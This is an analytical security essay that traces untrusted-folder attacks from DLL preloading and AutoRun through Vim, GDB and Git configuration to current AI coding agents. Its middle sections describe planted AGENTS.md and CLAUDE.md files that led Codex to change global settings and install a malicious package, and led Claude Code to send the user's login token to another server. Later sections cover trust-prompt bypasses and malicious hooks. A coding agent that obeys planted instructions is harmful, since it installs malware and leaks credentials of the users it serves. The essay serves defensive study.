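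Microsoft's *An update on the DLL preloading remote attack vector* (2010) explains that the tool came switched off, so installing it didn't change anything by itself. The network setting left local folders unprotected, including those on USB sticks and those that users unpacked from email attachments. The strictest setting covered these too, but one reader reported that it caused trouble with the address book in Outlook 2002. Microsoft's answer was to give Outlook an exception and leave the strict setting on for everything else.

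In mid-2011, Microsoft added programming interfaces that let a developer control where a whole program searches for libraries. According to Microsoft's reference page for one of them, the developer can choose from a short list of places that includes the program's own folder, the system folder and any folders the developer has explicitly added. The list doesn't include the current folder or PATH. This is better than asking developers to write a full path for every library, because one call at the start covers later calls that load libraries by bare name, though each developer still has to know about it.

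### Which plantings count as vulnerabilities

Researchers kept reporting planted libraries, and a 2018 Microsoft post explains how the company sorts these reports, mainly by the folder where the attacker has to put the library.

| Folder | What Microsoft does | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Current folder | Issues a security patch, usually rated Important | The victim may only have opened a document, and the folder may belong to the attacker |
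| The program's own folder | Considers a change in a future version | The folder is supposed to hold the program's code, and the victim has to put the library there or run the program from an unsafe place |
| A folder in PATH | Doesn't fix it | Only administrators should be able to write there |

Microsoft treats a PATH folder that ordinary users can write to as a separate, more serious flaw. Its policy therefore depends more on who can write to a folder than on the folder's position in the search order.

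Windows searches the program's own folder first because a computer often has several versions of a library, and the program needs to find the one its developers supplied. This is reasonably safe for a properly installed program, since Windows normally requires an administrator's permission to change anything in the installation folder.

A newly downloaded installer is different because its own folder is Downloads. A web page may have put a library there weeks earlier, and when the user runs the installer, Windows looks for libraries in that folder before the system folder. In the 2018 post, Microsoft accepts that a drive-by download could plant the library, but regards the attack as mainly social engineering, in which the attacker has to trick a person into doing something unwise. It recommends that an installer unpack its files into a new, randomly named temporary folder and work from there,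 since an attacker can't put a library in that folder in advance.

Windows 10 also added an optional protection called PreferSystem32, which makes Windows search the system folder for libraries before the program's own folder. This prevents a planted copy of a Windows library from loading. It doesn't help when the library isn't part of Windows, because the system folder has no copy to load instead.

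### What declined and what didn't

In the 2010 advisory, Microsoft kept a list of its own security bulletins for insecure library loading, with six from 2010, sixteen from 2011, six from 2012, none from 2013 and one from 2014. These counts suggest that Microsoft largely fixed the problem in about two years, but they are limited evidence because Microsoft later called the list a subset, it doesn't cover other companies' programs, and researchers may have looked less hard once the topic was old.

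The decline is still believable, because hardly any program needs a library from the folder of the document it is opening, so developers can usually remove the current folder from the library search without losing anything. The registry control's contribution is much harder to judge, since it only protected organisations that switched it on. Windows still searches the current folder by default, in fifth place, so a new program can repeat the old mistake.

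Attackers can also exploit the program's own folder, a technique called DLL side-loading. The attacker supplies a genuine program, often one validly signed by a well-known company, and puts a malicious library next to it with the name of a library the program will try to load. Reordering the search doesn't help much, because the attacker has delivered the whole folder. A better defence is to check the library itself. Microsoft (2014) recommended code signing and AppLocker, a Windows feature that lets administrators block libraries by path, publisher or file hash. Someone has to maintain those rules, which is realistic for a company but much less so for a home user.

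Microsoft gave these attacks a lower priority because they need social engineering, but recent reports suggest that this isn't much of an obstacle. iHLS, a security news site, describes a fake website for Anthropic's Claude that offered a "pro" version of the application. The download installed the real application, so everything appeared normal, but a hidden script added more components when the user launched it. Google Cloud describes malicious instructions similar to those in campaigns often attributed to North Korean actors, who pose as people setting technical challenges to get IT professionals to compromise their own devices. Neither account establishes that the attackers used side-loading, but together they show that people, including professionals, will unpack and run a stranger's files if the story is plausible.

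### An AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported a different kind of planted file, an AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. According to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, a coding agent running in that folder was following an instruction in the file when it tried to install a JavaScript package already known to be malicious. Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran.

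The file was 13 KB long and looked like routine engineering guidelines, with the harmful request near the end. Its length and dull tone seem to matter, since *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents refuse a short request to install the package.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security built a web page that saves such a file without a click, which proves that the route is possible but not that the attacker used it. Forever Security also calls the download silent, which is only partly true. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) cites a check by the news site BleepingComputer, which found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file without asking but show a notification, while Brave asks for approval.

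The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then tested whether agents would follow such files.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The AGENTS.md from the customer's computer | A CLAUDE.md that the researchers wrote |
| What it requested | A change to Codex's settings and the installation of the package | A settings change that sends the agent's traffic, with the user's login token, to another server |
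| How often the agent complied | More than 90% of attempts | About half of attempts |
| Where the change applies | Every later Codex session on the computer | The project |

Most of the Codex runs used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

The two rates don't measure how much safer one agent is than the other, because the files and requests differed. The researchers did find Claude Code much harder to fool, and a different attack worked on each agent. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve such a settings change and often refuses suspicious ones. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) adds that the researchers got Claude Code to run commands within the same session in only about a fifth of cases. Even so, losing a login token half the time is a serious problem for a user.

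The Codex result is the more worrying of the two because an AGENTS.md with project scope, which should have affected work in only one folder, led the model to edit the user's settings. That gave the file's author influence over every project on the machine, and deleting the AGENTS.md afterwards wouldn't undo the change.

Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. If those customers are companies, one employee could be enough for a company to count, so the share of people who do this could be much lower. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) mentions more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions that started in Downloads. This confirms that people do it, but measuring how common it is would require the total number of sessions. People have ordinary reasons for it, such as tidying the folder or working on a file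 they have just saved.

Claude Code also reads the folders above the one it starts in. KIberblick points out that it may therefore pick up the planted AGENTS.md from Downloads when a user starts it in a project unpacked into a subfolder there, if the project has no CLAUDE.md. The user's personal CLAUDE.md doesn't prevent this.

Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so it benefits if readers think the danger is large and the built-in protections are weak. David couldn't independently verify its usage figures, and KIberblick also treats them as unverified. The report's main claim is still easy to believe because vendors document that their agents load these files.

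### Is there anything to patch?

Forever Security writes that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch" because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed, like a browser that displays a phishing page. It attributes the problem to people trusting a folder that any website can write to. Neither company commented on the research, according to VPNLab.io, though both advise users to start agents in a project's folder.

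Apple and Microsoft took almost the same position in 2008. Each could say that its own product worked as intended and that the danger came from the combination of the two. Both were right in a narrow sense, but both changed their products within a year. Forever Security also writes that the web's ability to save files to Downloads "has never mattered" until now, which overlooks the Safari case and Microsoft's 2018 warning about installers.

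Microsoft's triage policy partly supports the company's position. Microsoft won't issue a security patch for an installer that loads a planted library from Downloads, because the user chose to run a program from an unsafe place. One could say the same about a user who starts an agent in such a place.

But the current-folder case is a closer match, because the agent program is installed elsewhere and Downloads is only the folder the user is working in. Someone who asks an agent to sort their downloads wants it to treat the files as data, just as someone who opens a document from a network share wants Word to read the document and ignore any code beside it. If Word loads that code, Microsoft considers it a vulnerability and patches it.

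A Windows program rarely needs to load a library from the current folder, but an AGENTS.md file is supposed to be there, so OpenAI can't stop Codex from reading that folder without removing a feature people rely on. Microsoft faced a milder version of this problem in 2010. Its registry control is a useful precedent because it let administrators block libraries from network folders while still allowing local ones.

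Agent vendors could distinguish between folders too. Downloads and the desktop are almost never the root of a project, so an agent could skip instruction files there unless the user agrees to load them. Browsers also usually mark the files they save, and the operating system uses that mark to decide when to prompt the user before running a downloaded program. An agent could check for the same mark on an AGENTS.md file. This check wouldn't cover files that arrived through Git, and some tools drop the mark when they unpack an archive, but it would address the route that Forever Security demonstrated.

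Codex's trust check wasn't enough in this case. Markovic explains that Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, and that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. The user's decision to trust the folder remains in effect even though websites can keep adding files to it.

Vendors could also limit the damage after a model has followed a bad instruction. The Codex attack depended on the model changing settings that apply to the whole computer. If the agent program itself blocked these changes unless the user approved them, an attacker who planted a file could still mislead the model but would find it much harder to affect other projects. Claude Code's approval step partly does this, but users who auto-approve everything lose its protection.

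Until vendors make changes like these, the main defence is to start agents only in projects you know, which is sensible and free. Microsoft gave similar advice in 2010 about opening files from unfamiliar network shares, but later patched its programs because it couldn't count on everyone to follow it.

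## Project settings that run code when a folder is opened

The AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder worked only if a model followed its instructions, whereas a command in a settings file does not depend on the model to run. Text editors and debuggers accepted such files from projects decades before coding agents did. The files help a team indent code the same way and let a debugger display the project's data in a more useful form.

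### Vim and Emacs

The text editor Vim can read settings from a configuration file in the current folder. It does so only if the user turns on an option called exrc, which Vim's documentation advises against because a downloaded package could contain a hostile configuration file. Another option, secure, blocks shell commands and file writing in the local file, but on Unix it applies only when someone else owns that file. This made sense on a shared computer, where a stranger's file belonged to the stranger's account. When a developer clones a repository, the developer owns the new files, so the restriction doesn't apply no matter who wrote them.

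Vim can also take settings from a modeline, a line near the top or bottom of the opened file that sets options such as tab width. Modelines can't run commands directly, and they can set only some options. A few of those options contain expressions that determine, for example, which lines of a long file to collapse. Vim evaluates these expressions in a sandbox that forbids dangerous operations.

In 2019, Armin Razmjou found that a Vim command that reads keystrokes from a file and executes them didn't check whether it was running in Vim's sandbox (CVE-2019-12735). An attacker could write a text file that ran commands on the reader's machine as soon as it was opened. Neovim, an editor derived from Vim, had the same flaw.

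Vim's developers added the missing check in version 8.1.1365. In the next patch, they stopped modelines from setting options that contain expressions unless the user allows it. The second change is probably more valuable because it still protects most users if the sandbox has another vulnerability.

The Emacs editor reads variables from the file a user opens and from a settings file that covers a whole folder. These settings can include code in Emacs Lisp, the editor's own programming language. As a defence, the author of an Emacs feature can declare which values are harmless, such as any whole number for the width of a line, and Emacs applies those silently. It shows the user any other values and asks whether to apply them. The user can also mark those exact values as safe for the future, except for variables that the developers class as risky, such as the list of folders from which Emacs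 loads code.

This list covers only settings. In late 2024, Eshel Yaron showed that Emacs could run code from an Emacs Lisp file that contained no settings. Such a file can define macros, which are code that Emacs runs while analysing the program. Emacs did this analysis when the user asked it to complete a name or had turned on automatic error checking. Emacs 30.1, released in February 2025, added a setting called trusted-content, which lists the files and folders the user trusts. It is empty by default, and Emacs doesn't do the risky analysis on files outside it.

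### GDB, direnv and Neovim

GDB, the GNU debugger, runs commands from a file called .gdbinit in the current folder, and these commands can start other programs. A 2005 vulnerability record, CVE-2005-1705, describes an attack in which one user of a machine leaves such a file in a folder where another user will run GDB.

GDB 7.5, released in 2012, introduced the auto-load safe path, a list of folders from which GDB may automatically load files such as .gdbinit. By default, the list contains only folders that belong to GDB's own installation. If GDB finds a .gdbinit anywhere else, it prints a warning instead of running the file and explains how to allow it. The warning also explains how to turn off the protection for every folder, which is about as easy as allowing one project. Entries in the safe path don't expire, so if a project's maintainers later change .gdbinit, GDB runs the new version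 without a warning.

direnv, a tool that sets environment variables when a user enters a folder, deals with later changes. Its project file, .envrc, is a shell script, so no list of harmless keys would help. When the user approves the script, direnv stores a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of the file's location and contents. If anyone changes a single character, the hash no longer matches and direnv blocks the file until the user approves it again.

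Neovim adopted the same idea in version 0.9, released in 2023. A user who turns on exrc can view a project's configuration file before allowing it to run, and Neovim asks again if the contents change. But this kind of approval covers only the file itself. direnv, for example, doesn't check a second script that an approved .envrc loads.

### AutoRun: the same update, first optional and then automatic

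These projects didn't measure how many attacks their defences prevented. Microsoft did have infection figures for AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start a program when a user inserted a disc or USB stick. A settings file on the disc or stick specified which program to run. Software companies used this to start installers from CDs, while worms such as Conficker copied themselves to USB sticks so that the next computer would run them. According to The Register (2011), malware had abused the feature for more than a decade by the time Microsoft restricted it.

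Microsoft announced the restriction in April 2009 and built it into Windows 7. It applied to USB sticks but not to CDs. Microsoft's *Changes in Windows to meet changes in threat landscape* (2009) explains that malware doesn't generally spread through CD-ROMs because it can't write to them. In November 2009, Microsoft offered the same restriction for older versions of Windows as an update that users had to get from its Download Center and install themselves. In February 2011, it began delivering the update through Windows Update.

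By May 2011, infections per scanned computer from malware that uses AutoRun to spread had fallen by 59% on Windows XP and 74% on Windows Vista compared with 2010, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-related malware declines and the June 2011 security bulletin release* (2011). The Register reports 1.3 million fewer infections on the two systems in the three months after the change than in the three months before. In December, Microsoft (2011) put the decline across all versions of Windows at 68%.

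eWeek and Threatpost's *AutoRun Infections Plummet Following Upgrade* break the results down by service pack, Microsoft's term for a major update to a version of Windows.

| Version | Did it get the restriction in February 2011? | Change in infections |
|---|---|---|
| Windows XP Service Pack 2 | No, Microsoft no longer supported it | Little change |
| Windows XP Service Pack 3 | Yes | Down 62% |
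| Windows Vista Service Pack 1 | Yes | Down 68% |
| Windows Vista Service Pack 2 | Yes | Down 82% |
| Windows 7 | It already had it | Little change |

This is unusually good evidence for a change of default. If the worms had been dying out, or if antivirus software had improved, infections should have fallen on XP Service Pack 2 and Windows 7 too. It wasn't a controlled experiment, since people who hadn't installed a free service pack probably differed from other users in other ways. *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update* (Shostack, 2011) also explains that much of this malware spreads by several routes, so Microsoft doesn't know which infections came through AutoRun. But if AutoRun had been a minor route, restricting it wouldn't have made so much difference.

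The update was already available as an optional download in 2010, the baseline year, so the fall mostly reflects the added effect of delivering it automatically. Perl, Go and PostgreSQL also moved from advice to safer defaults, but there are no comparable figures for them.

Microsoft changed the AutoRun default even though it labelled the update "non-security", on the grounds that AutoRun worked as designed and so wasn't a vulnerability. Shostack calls it "not a bug, it's a feature". Forever Security makes much the same argument about agents that follow a planted AGENTS.md and concludes that there is nothing to patch.

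The change was a problem for some device makers that depended on automatic start. They adopted U3, which makes part of a USB stick look like a CD to Windows. An attacker could have done the same, although Shostack wrote that Microsoft hadn't seen malware use the CD exception. Microsoft also published a tool for customers who wanted the old behaviour back.

### Claude Code's settings and the trust prompt

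A project's settings file for Claude Code can define hooks, set environment variables and approve MCP servers, so it can do roughly what .gdbinit and .envrc can do together. Claude Code's main protection is the trust prompt. Most of the flaws below involve something that happened before the user answered it.

Two early vulnerabilities in Claude Code, which the vulnerability database CVELogic lists as CVE-2025-59828 and CVE-2025-65099, involved Yarn, a JavaScript package manager. When Claude Code checked Yarn's version number, Yarn loaded plugins from the project and ran their code before the user had accepted the prompt to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed both vulnerabilities in version 1.0.39.

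*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three further flaws found by the security company Check Point. The first involved hooks, and the researchers reported it to Anthropic on 21 July 2025. The trust prompt mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and Claude Code did ask before running ordinary shell commands, so the researchers expected it to ask before running hooks too. Instead, a test hook opened the calculator as soon as they accepted the trust prompt.

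Anthropic responded by rewording the warning to make clear that Claude Code could execute files in the folder without further confirmation, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), a copy of the official advisory. Hooks still ran after the user accepted one general prompt, so the change helped only people who read it. Wording is also easy to weaken later. Adversa AI, a security vendor, writes that the prompt "used to" warn about MCP servers in the project.

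Donenfeld and Vanunu then looked for a way around the new prompt. Claude Code had settings that approved MCP servers in advance, so that teams didn't have to approve the same servers on every machine. It accepted these settings from the repository, so the person who supplied the servers could also approve them. In the test, the server's command opened the calculator on top of the prompt before the user could read it. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that no project server starts before the user approves it, regardless of the repository's settings.

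The last of the three flaws exposed the user's API key rather than running commands. A project could set the address where Claude Code sends its model requests. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust prompt, and each included the API key, which is used to identify and bill the account. An attacker could get the key even if the user then refused to trust the folder. With a stolen key, the researchers could read and delete files that a whole team had stored in a shared workspace. The official severity score is 5.3 out of 10, which seems low for that outcome.

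NIST's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* describes this flaw as a leak that occurs before the user confirms trust. Anthropic's patch postponed all network requests until the user had done so, but a redirected address was still unsafe afterward. In October 2026, Forever Security used the same kind of redirection to obtain a login token, this time by planting a CLAUDE.md that got the model to change the settings.

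Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, reported similar flaws. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two project settings that could run commands before the prompt appeared, as well as a separate problem with Git's configuration. One setting names a script that supplies the user's API key, and the other defines hooks. Check Point's test hook had run after the user accepted the prompt, but Sonar's could run even if the user would have refused. Nizry notes that project settings override the user's own, so the repository's value applied. Anthropic's patch made these commands wait for the user's answer.

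| Flaw | Official record | Affected versions | Release date of the fixed version | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks ran after an unclear prompt | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6, no CVE number | Before 1.0.87 | About 22 August 2025 | The wording of the prompt |
| MCP servers started before approval | CVE-2025-59536 | Before 1.0.111 | 10 September 2025 | Servers wait for approval |
| Redirected requests leaked the API key | CVE-2026-21852 | Before 2.0.65 | 11 December 2025 | Requests wait for trust |
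| Key script and hooks ran before the prompt | None in Sonar's report | Before 2.0.71 | 16 December 2025 | Commands wait for trust |

GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), which also reproduces the official advisory, describes code that runs before the user accepts the prompt. That description fits the MCP flaw but not the hooks flaw, and Check Point's timeline is consistent with this. The CVE is easy to misattribute to the hooks flaw because Check Point's title lists two CVE numbers for three flaws.

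The dates in the table come from Anthropic's changelog. Check Point gives later dates for two of the fixes, 22 September and 28 December, perhaps because it recorded when it confirmed them. The changelog entries for versions 1.0.111, 2.0.65 and 2.0.71 don't mention security. CVELogic's table, whose newest entry dates from May 2026, lists no CVE fixed in 2.0.71. Sonar didn't publish its post until 30 April 2026, according to Armor1's *What "Code That Runs Before You Click Trust" Means*. Claude Code normally updates itself, so most users were probably safe by then. A company that installed updates by hand and relied on CVE records or release notes could easily have missed the 2.0.71 fix.

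### More ways around the prompt in 2026

Running commands only after the trust prompt doesn't help if a repository can make Claude Code skip the prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) describes how Claude Code read the permission mode, which determines how often it asks before acting, from the project's settings before deciding whether to show the prompt. A repository could set the mode that bypasses permission checks, and Claude Code would then open the folder without asking about trust. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.53 but only later stopped projects from setting that mode.

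In Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, a repository could also pass as a folder the user had already trusted. Git lets one project have several working folders, and Claude Code used a file in the repository to identify a folder's project. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) explains that Claude Code didn't check the file's contents, so an attacker who knew or guessed the location of a trusted project could make the file point there. Claude Code then ran the repository's hooks immediately.

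*Claude Code Changelog*, an unofficial Japanese summary of the releases, lists another fix in version 2.1.69, released on 5 March 2026, about six months after the first. Before that, Claude Code could silently enable all of a project's MCP servers the first time it ran. The result was similar to what Check Point found, though the cause may have been different.

An attacker can sometimes change a project's settings without committing a settings file to the repository. In February 2026, CVELogic listed three flaws that let an attacker use Claude Code, or a program it had started, to write to the project's settings folder. In one, the sandbox protected the shared settings file only if it existed when the session started, so malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add a hook to it. The hook could remain after that session ended. Anthropic fixed the last of the three flaws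 in version 2.1.2.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic was still adding to the actions that wait for a trust prompt. A user can give Claude Code access to a second folder, and that folder's settings can register marketplaces, which are sources of plugins. Claude Code used to register them if the user had trusted the main project. According to Anthropic, since 6 November it has waited until the user accepts a separate trust prompt for the second folder.

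### Hooks in malicious packages

In May 2026, attackers published packages that contained Claude Code hooks. One was auth-javascript, which imitated a real package called auth-js and was published on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. OSV, an open database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, lists it as MAL-2026-3648 in *Malicious code in auth-javascript (npm)* (2026). Installing the package ran a program that stole developers' credentials. The package also contained a Claude Code settings file with a hook that ran the same program at the start of a session. Google's open-source security team later linked the package to IronWorm, a campaign that uses stolen credentials to publish more infected packages.

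The security company that found the package counted five packages with the same program, published by two accounts within an hour. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* explains why an attacker would want both an installation script and a session-start hook. The script runs once, while the hook can run every time the developer opens the project, possibly for weeks.

SafeDep may overstate how well this worked. The settings file was in the package's own folder, among the project's installed dependencies, but Claude Code normally reads shared settings from the project the user is working in. The hook would then run only if someone started Claude Code in the package's folder or the settings file was copied to the project's root. SafeDep mentions such copying in its clean-up advice, but neither SafeDep nor OSV describes a victim whose machine ran the hook. The packages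 show that attackers had adopted the technique, but not that the hooks gave them anything the installation script did not.

A larger attack followed on 19 May. Pico's *323 npm Packages Compromised in 39 Minutes* describes a worm that took over one npm account, published more than 600 malicious versions of existing packages and installed a Claude Code session-start hook. The trust prompt may not stop a hook that malware adds to a project's own settings, because the developer has probably already trusted that project.

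### Choosing between the defences

Loading nothing until the user approves works only if every part of the program follows that rule. GDB's developers had to block only a few kinds of file, but Claude Code does much more at startup, including running Git, contacting Anthropic's servers and preparing MCP servers. Researchers found that several of these steps ran before the approval prompt. If developers fix them one at a time, they could make the same mistake in the next new feature. A safer design would show the prompt before any other part of the program can read the project's files. Claude Code would need a small exception because it applies a project's deny and ask rules immediately, but it could read just those rules before the prompt.

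A program can avoid most prompts by keeping a list of harmless settings, such as tab width, that it applies without asking the user. But it is hard to decide which settings are harmless. Vim's developers allowed options whose values turned out to be usable for running shell commands. In Claude Code, the address for model requests looks like plain data, but it let an attacker collect API keys. Developers therefore have to consider what the program does with each value, and check again whenever they change the program.

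Of these defences, only approval of exact content covers settings that change after the user has trusted a project. If a colleague's commit or a malicious package adds a hook, the hash changes and the program asks for approval again. Codex already asks users to approve each hook. The extra prompts are a burden in projects whose settings change often, and people may start to accept them automatically. Approving the settings also doesn't cover the script or other tool that a hook usually starts, so an attacker can change that script without changing the approved settings file.

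Changing the default is the option with the best evidence, which comes from AutoRun, and it causes little disruption when few people need the feature. Few people probably need project hooks, since Galster and colleagues found that most projects used only the simpler ways to configure an agent. Anthropic could leave a project's hooks off until the user enables them for that project, and ask again whenever the hooks change. Neovim already works much like this, since exrc is off by default and each file needs approval. Teams that rely on hooks would have to take one extra step on each machine.

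That would protect someone who clones a stranger's repository, but it would do much less against the npm packages, because their installation script had already run with the developer's permissions. A program with those permissions can enable the hooks itself or edit the file where the agent records the user's approvals.

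## Git's repository configuration and the programs that call Git

Git keeps a project's history and a configuration file in a folder called .git at the top of the repository. Some settings in that file name programs for Git to run. Coding agents call Git frequently, often before the user has approved anything. An attacker who controls the configuration file may therefore be able to run code without changing the agent's own settings.

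### The repository's value wins

Git reads three configuration files. The system file covers everyone on the computer, the user file covers one person, and the file in .git covers one repository. Sonar explained in 2022 that each file overrides the one before it, so the repository's value takes precedence. Only a value given on the command line for a single call ranks higher. Because the system file ranks lowest, an administrator can't use it to enforce a value in every repository, unlike Claude Code's managed settings, which override everything else.

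Some Git settings name programs for Git to run, such as the editor for commit messages and the helper that supplies passwords. In *What is Git's Security Boundary?*, Stolee (2022) calls the full list of these settings "quite long" and notes that most of them are useful because people want different values in different repositories.

Most of the attacks below use core.fsmonitor, a setting that Git introduced in January 2018. It names a helper program that reports which files may have changed, which saves time in large projects because Git doesn't have to check every file. Git runs the helper during many everyday commands, including git status, which lists changed files. Git also has hooks of its own, scripts that it runs at moments such as a commit. Steven explains in *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor* that these hooks are less useful to an attacker because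 they run only when the user does something specific.

### Cloned and copied repositories

When someone clones a repository, Git creates a new .git folder on their machine and downloads the history into it. It doesn't copy the original repository's configuration or hooks. According to Git's manual, cloning an untrusted project and reading its history is therefore generally safe.

By contrast, an archive, a synced folder or a USB stick carries the whole .git folder, including the configuration. The manual warns against running Git commands in such a folder if it comes from an untrusted source. It recommends cloning the folder first to get a clean copy, though this also carries some risk because Git has to read the untrusted repository.

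This makes Git's configuration harder to exploit than Claude Code's project settings, which are ordinary project files that arrive with every clone. Git's developers also protect the .git folder from outside changes. When a 2014 flaw let a malicious server overwrite files in the user's .git folder, they treated it as a vulnerability in Git and fixed it.

Bare repositories leave one gap in this boundary. A bare repository, mostly used on servers, has no working files and contains only what would normally be inside .git. Git does not allow a .git folder in a project's history, but it does allow a bare repository in a subfolder. Cloning the project then copies the bare repository's configuration too, and Git applies it if the user runs a Git command in that subfolder.

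### What Git's own defences cover

Git's developers added two protections in 2022, the first in response to CVE-2022-24765, a flaw that affected shared computers. If the current folder has no .git folder, Git looks in the folders above it, much as Claude Code does for CLAUDE.md. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) explains that another user of the machine could create a .git folder in a shared location above the victim's current folder, such as the top of the C drive on Windows. Git would then read the configuration in that .git folder whenever the victim ran a command outside a repository.

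Since version 2.35.2, released in April 2022, Git by default refuses to use a repository owned by another user. People who share a repository on purpose can list it as an exception in the safe.directory setting. Stolee points out that these users remain exposed, because an attacker who takes over one colleague's account can change the shared configuration and attack the others through it.

The ownership check doesn't protect against files from an archive, because the user who unpacks the archive owns the resulting files, whoever wrote them. Vim's secure option has the same weakness.

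Git 2.38 added the second protection, safe.bareRepository, in October 2022. If a user sets it to "explicit", Git works with a bare repository only when the user or the calling program names it directly, so it ignores one hidden in a clone. The setting is still off by default. Schindelin (2026), in *safe.bareRepository*, proposed turning it on by default in Git 3.0. Git's *Upcoming breaking changes* now lists the change, but Git 3.0 has no release date.

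Both settings would be useless if a repository's own configuration could mark it as safe. Git therefore reads them only from protected configuration, meaning the system file, the user file and the command line. Git's *Documentation* explains that an attacker who controls one of those sources can do plenty of harm without Git, so ignoring them would add little protection, while a repository's own file is fairly easy to control. Claude Code needed a similar rule for its permission mode.

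| How the hostile configuration arrives | Git's protection | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| In another user's repository on a shared computer | Ownership check, with exceptions in safe.directory | Yes, since 2.35.2 |
| In a bare repository hidden inside a clone | safe.bareRepository set to "explicit" | Not before Git 3.0 |
| In an ordinary repository that the user unpacked or copied | None | |

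### Why Git still runs these programs

The last row of the table reflects a deliberate choice. Steven reported the problem to Git's security team in September 2021 and got the impression that they shared his view that these settings are features and that the vulnerable program is the one that runs Git on an untrusted repository. The team had no plans to change the behaviour. Some of the vendors Steven contacted disagreed and thought that Git should be safe to run anywhere.

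Git's developers have discussed stricter designs since then. In April 2022, Stolee suggested letting a repository choose only among programs already approved in the system file, the user file or a list of known tools. This would have protected people who unpack archives, but it would also have removed the folder where repositories keep their hooks. Stolee doubted that the developers could be sure they had converted every place where Git starts another program.

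In October 2025, *Secure git against involuntary arb. code execution without feature loss* (Lohmann, 2025) proposed that Git put a secret token in each repository the user creates or clones and refuse to run configured programs in any other repository. brian m. carlson replied that the ownership check had already broken containers and shared repositories and that the token would break them too. Anyone who could read the token in one repository could copy it into another. carlson preferred a setting that limits which programs a repository's configuration may start.

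Jeff King first wanted to settle how Git should behave in an unsafe repository, and suggested that it ignore the repository's configuration file and hooks. Programs such as shell prompts could then turn on this mode when they call Git. Lohmann submitted patches for an "assume unsafe" mode a few days later, but in September 2026 Git's manual still warned that Git runs commands from an untrusted .git folder as usual.

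Git's position is reasonable for someone who types Git commands in their own projects. It works less well for programs that call Git in the background, because their developers have to know about the danger and their users may not realise that Git is running. Lohmann reported that every Git user he asked, except one core maintainer, was surprised by how simple the attack was.

### Editors and shell prompts

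Code editors were among the first programs to have this problem. They run Git as soon as a user opens a folder, to show the current branch and any changed files. In 2021, Steven and, independently, two researchers at Sonar found that a repository from an archive could run code this way.

Microsoft's Visual Studio Code already asked users whether they trusted a folder, but its Git extension ran before they answered. In December 2021 Microsoft disabled the extension in untrusted folders (CVE-2021-43891), and JetBrains made a similar change to its editors. GitHub decided not to fix its Atom editor. In Visual Studio 2019, a separate Microsoft product, the code could run after the user saw a warning and chose not to open the project.

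Shell prompts that display the current branch, including the prompt script that comes with Git, had the same flaw, and entering the folder was enough to trigger it. The fish shell's developers fixed their prompt in March 2022 by overriding core.fsmonitor each time fish calls Git. Sonar advised developers not to rely on such overrides alone, because a repository has other ways to make Git start a program and listing the safe settings would be very hard. It recommended leaving Git features off until the user agrees to them.

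### Claude Code in 2025

Anthropic took two attempts to fix a flaw in Claude Code. Nizry found that Claude Code ran `git status` before the user had answered the trust prompt, which allowed a repository's `core.fsmonitor` setting to run code. In version 2.0.34, released on 5 November 2025, Claude Code stopped running the command before approval.

But version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the prompt. Several of Nizry's first ideas for exploiting them failed, partly because Claude Code didn't run Git in an interactive terminal. Nizry then found a setting that names the program Git uses to check signatures on commits, and one of the five commands could make Git run that program. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.0.71, along with the project-settings flaws that Nizry also reported.

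The fix for the first flaw didn't last. Manifold Security found that Claude Code 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026, ran Git at startup in the old, unsafe way.

### GitSpawn

Manifold published that finding on 1 September 2026 in a report called GitSpawn, which describes eight flaws in seven coding agents. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the common cause is that the agents run Git in the background to check the current branch and which files have changed, without disabling the repository's configuration.

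The agent program makes these Git calls itself, so its controls on the model's commands don't apply. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's description of a flaw in Codex that let the helper run outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt. The helper had all the user's permissions. In goose, an open-source agent, a repository's code could run before the program contacted a model.

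All of this requires a repository that arrives as files with its .git folder intact. That is a real limit, but developers receive projects as archives from clients and colleagues, and may well ask an agent to explain the contents.

| Agent | Status |
|---|---|
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.131.0 of the command-line program, and in the desktop versions |
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Cursor | Fixed, apparently without an advisory |
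| Claude Code, first finding | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, second finding | Unpatched in 2.1.252 |
| Qwen Code | Unpatched in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | Unpatched in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | Unpatched in 0.21.0 |

The four "unpatched" entries come from Manifold's retest on 1 September. As of early December, no vendor seems to have publicly confirmed a fix for any of the four, though some may have released one without announcing it. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) reports that Claude Code's changelog entries for 2.0.34 and 2.1.196 don't mention Git, although both versions contained fixes.

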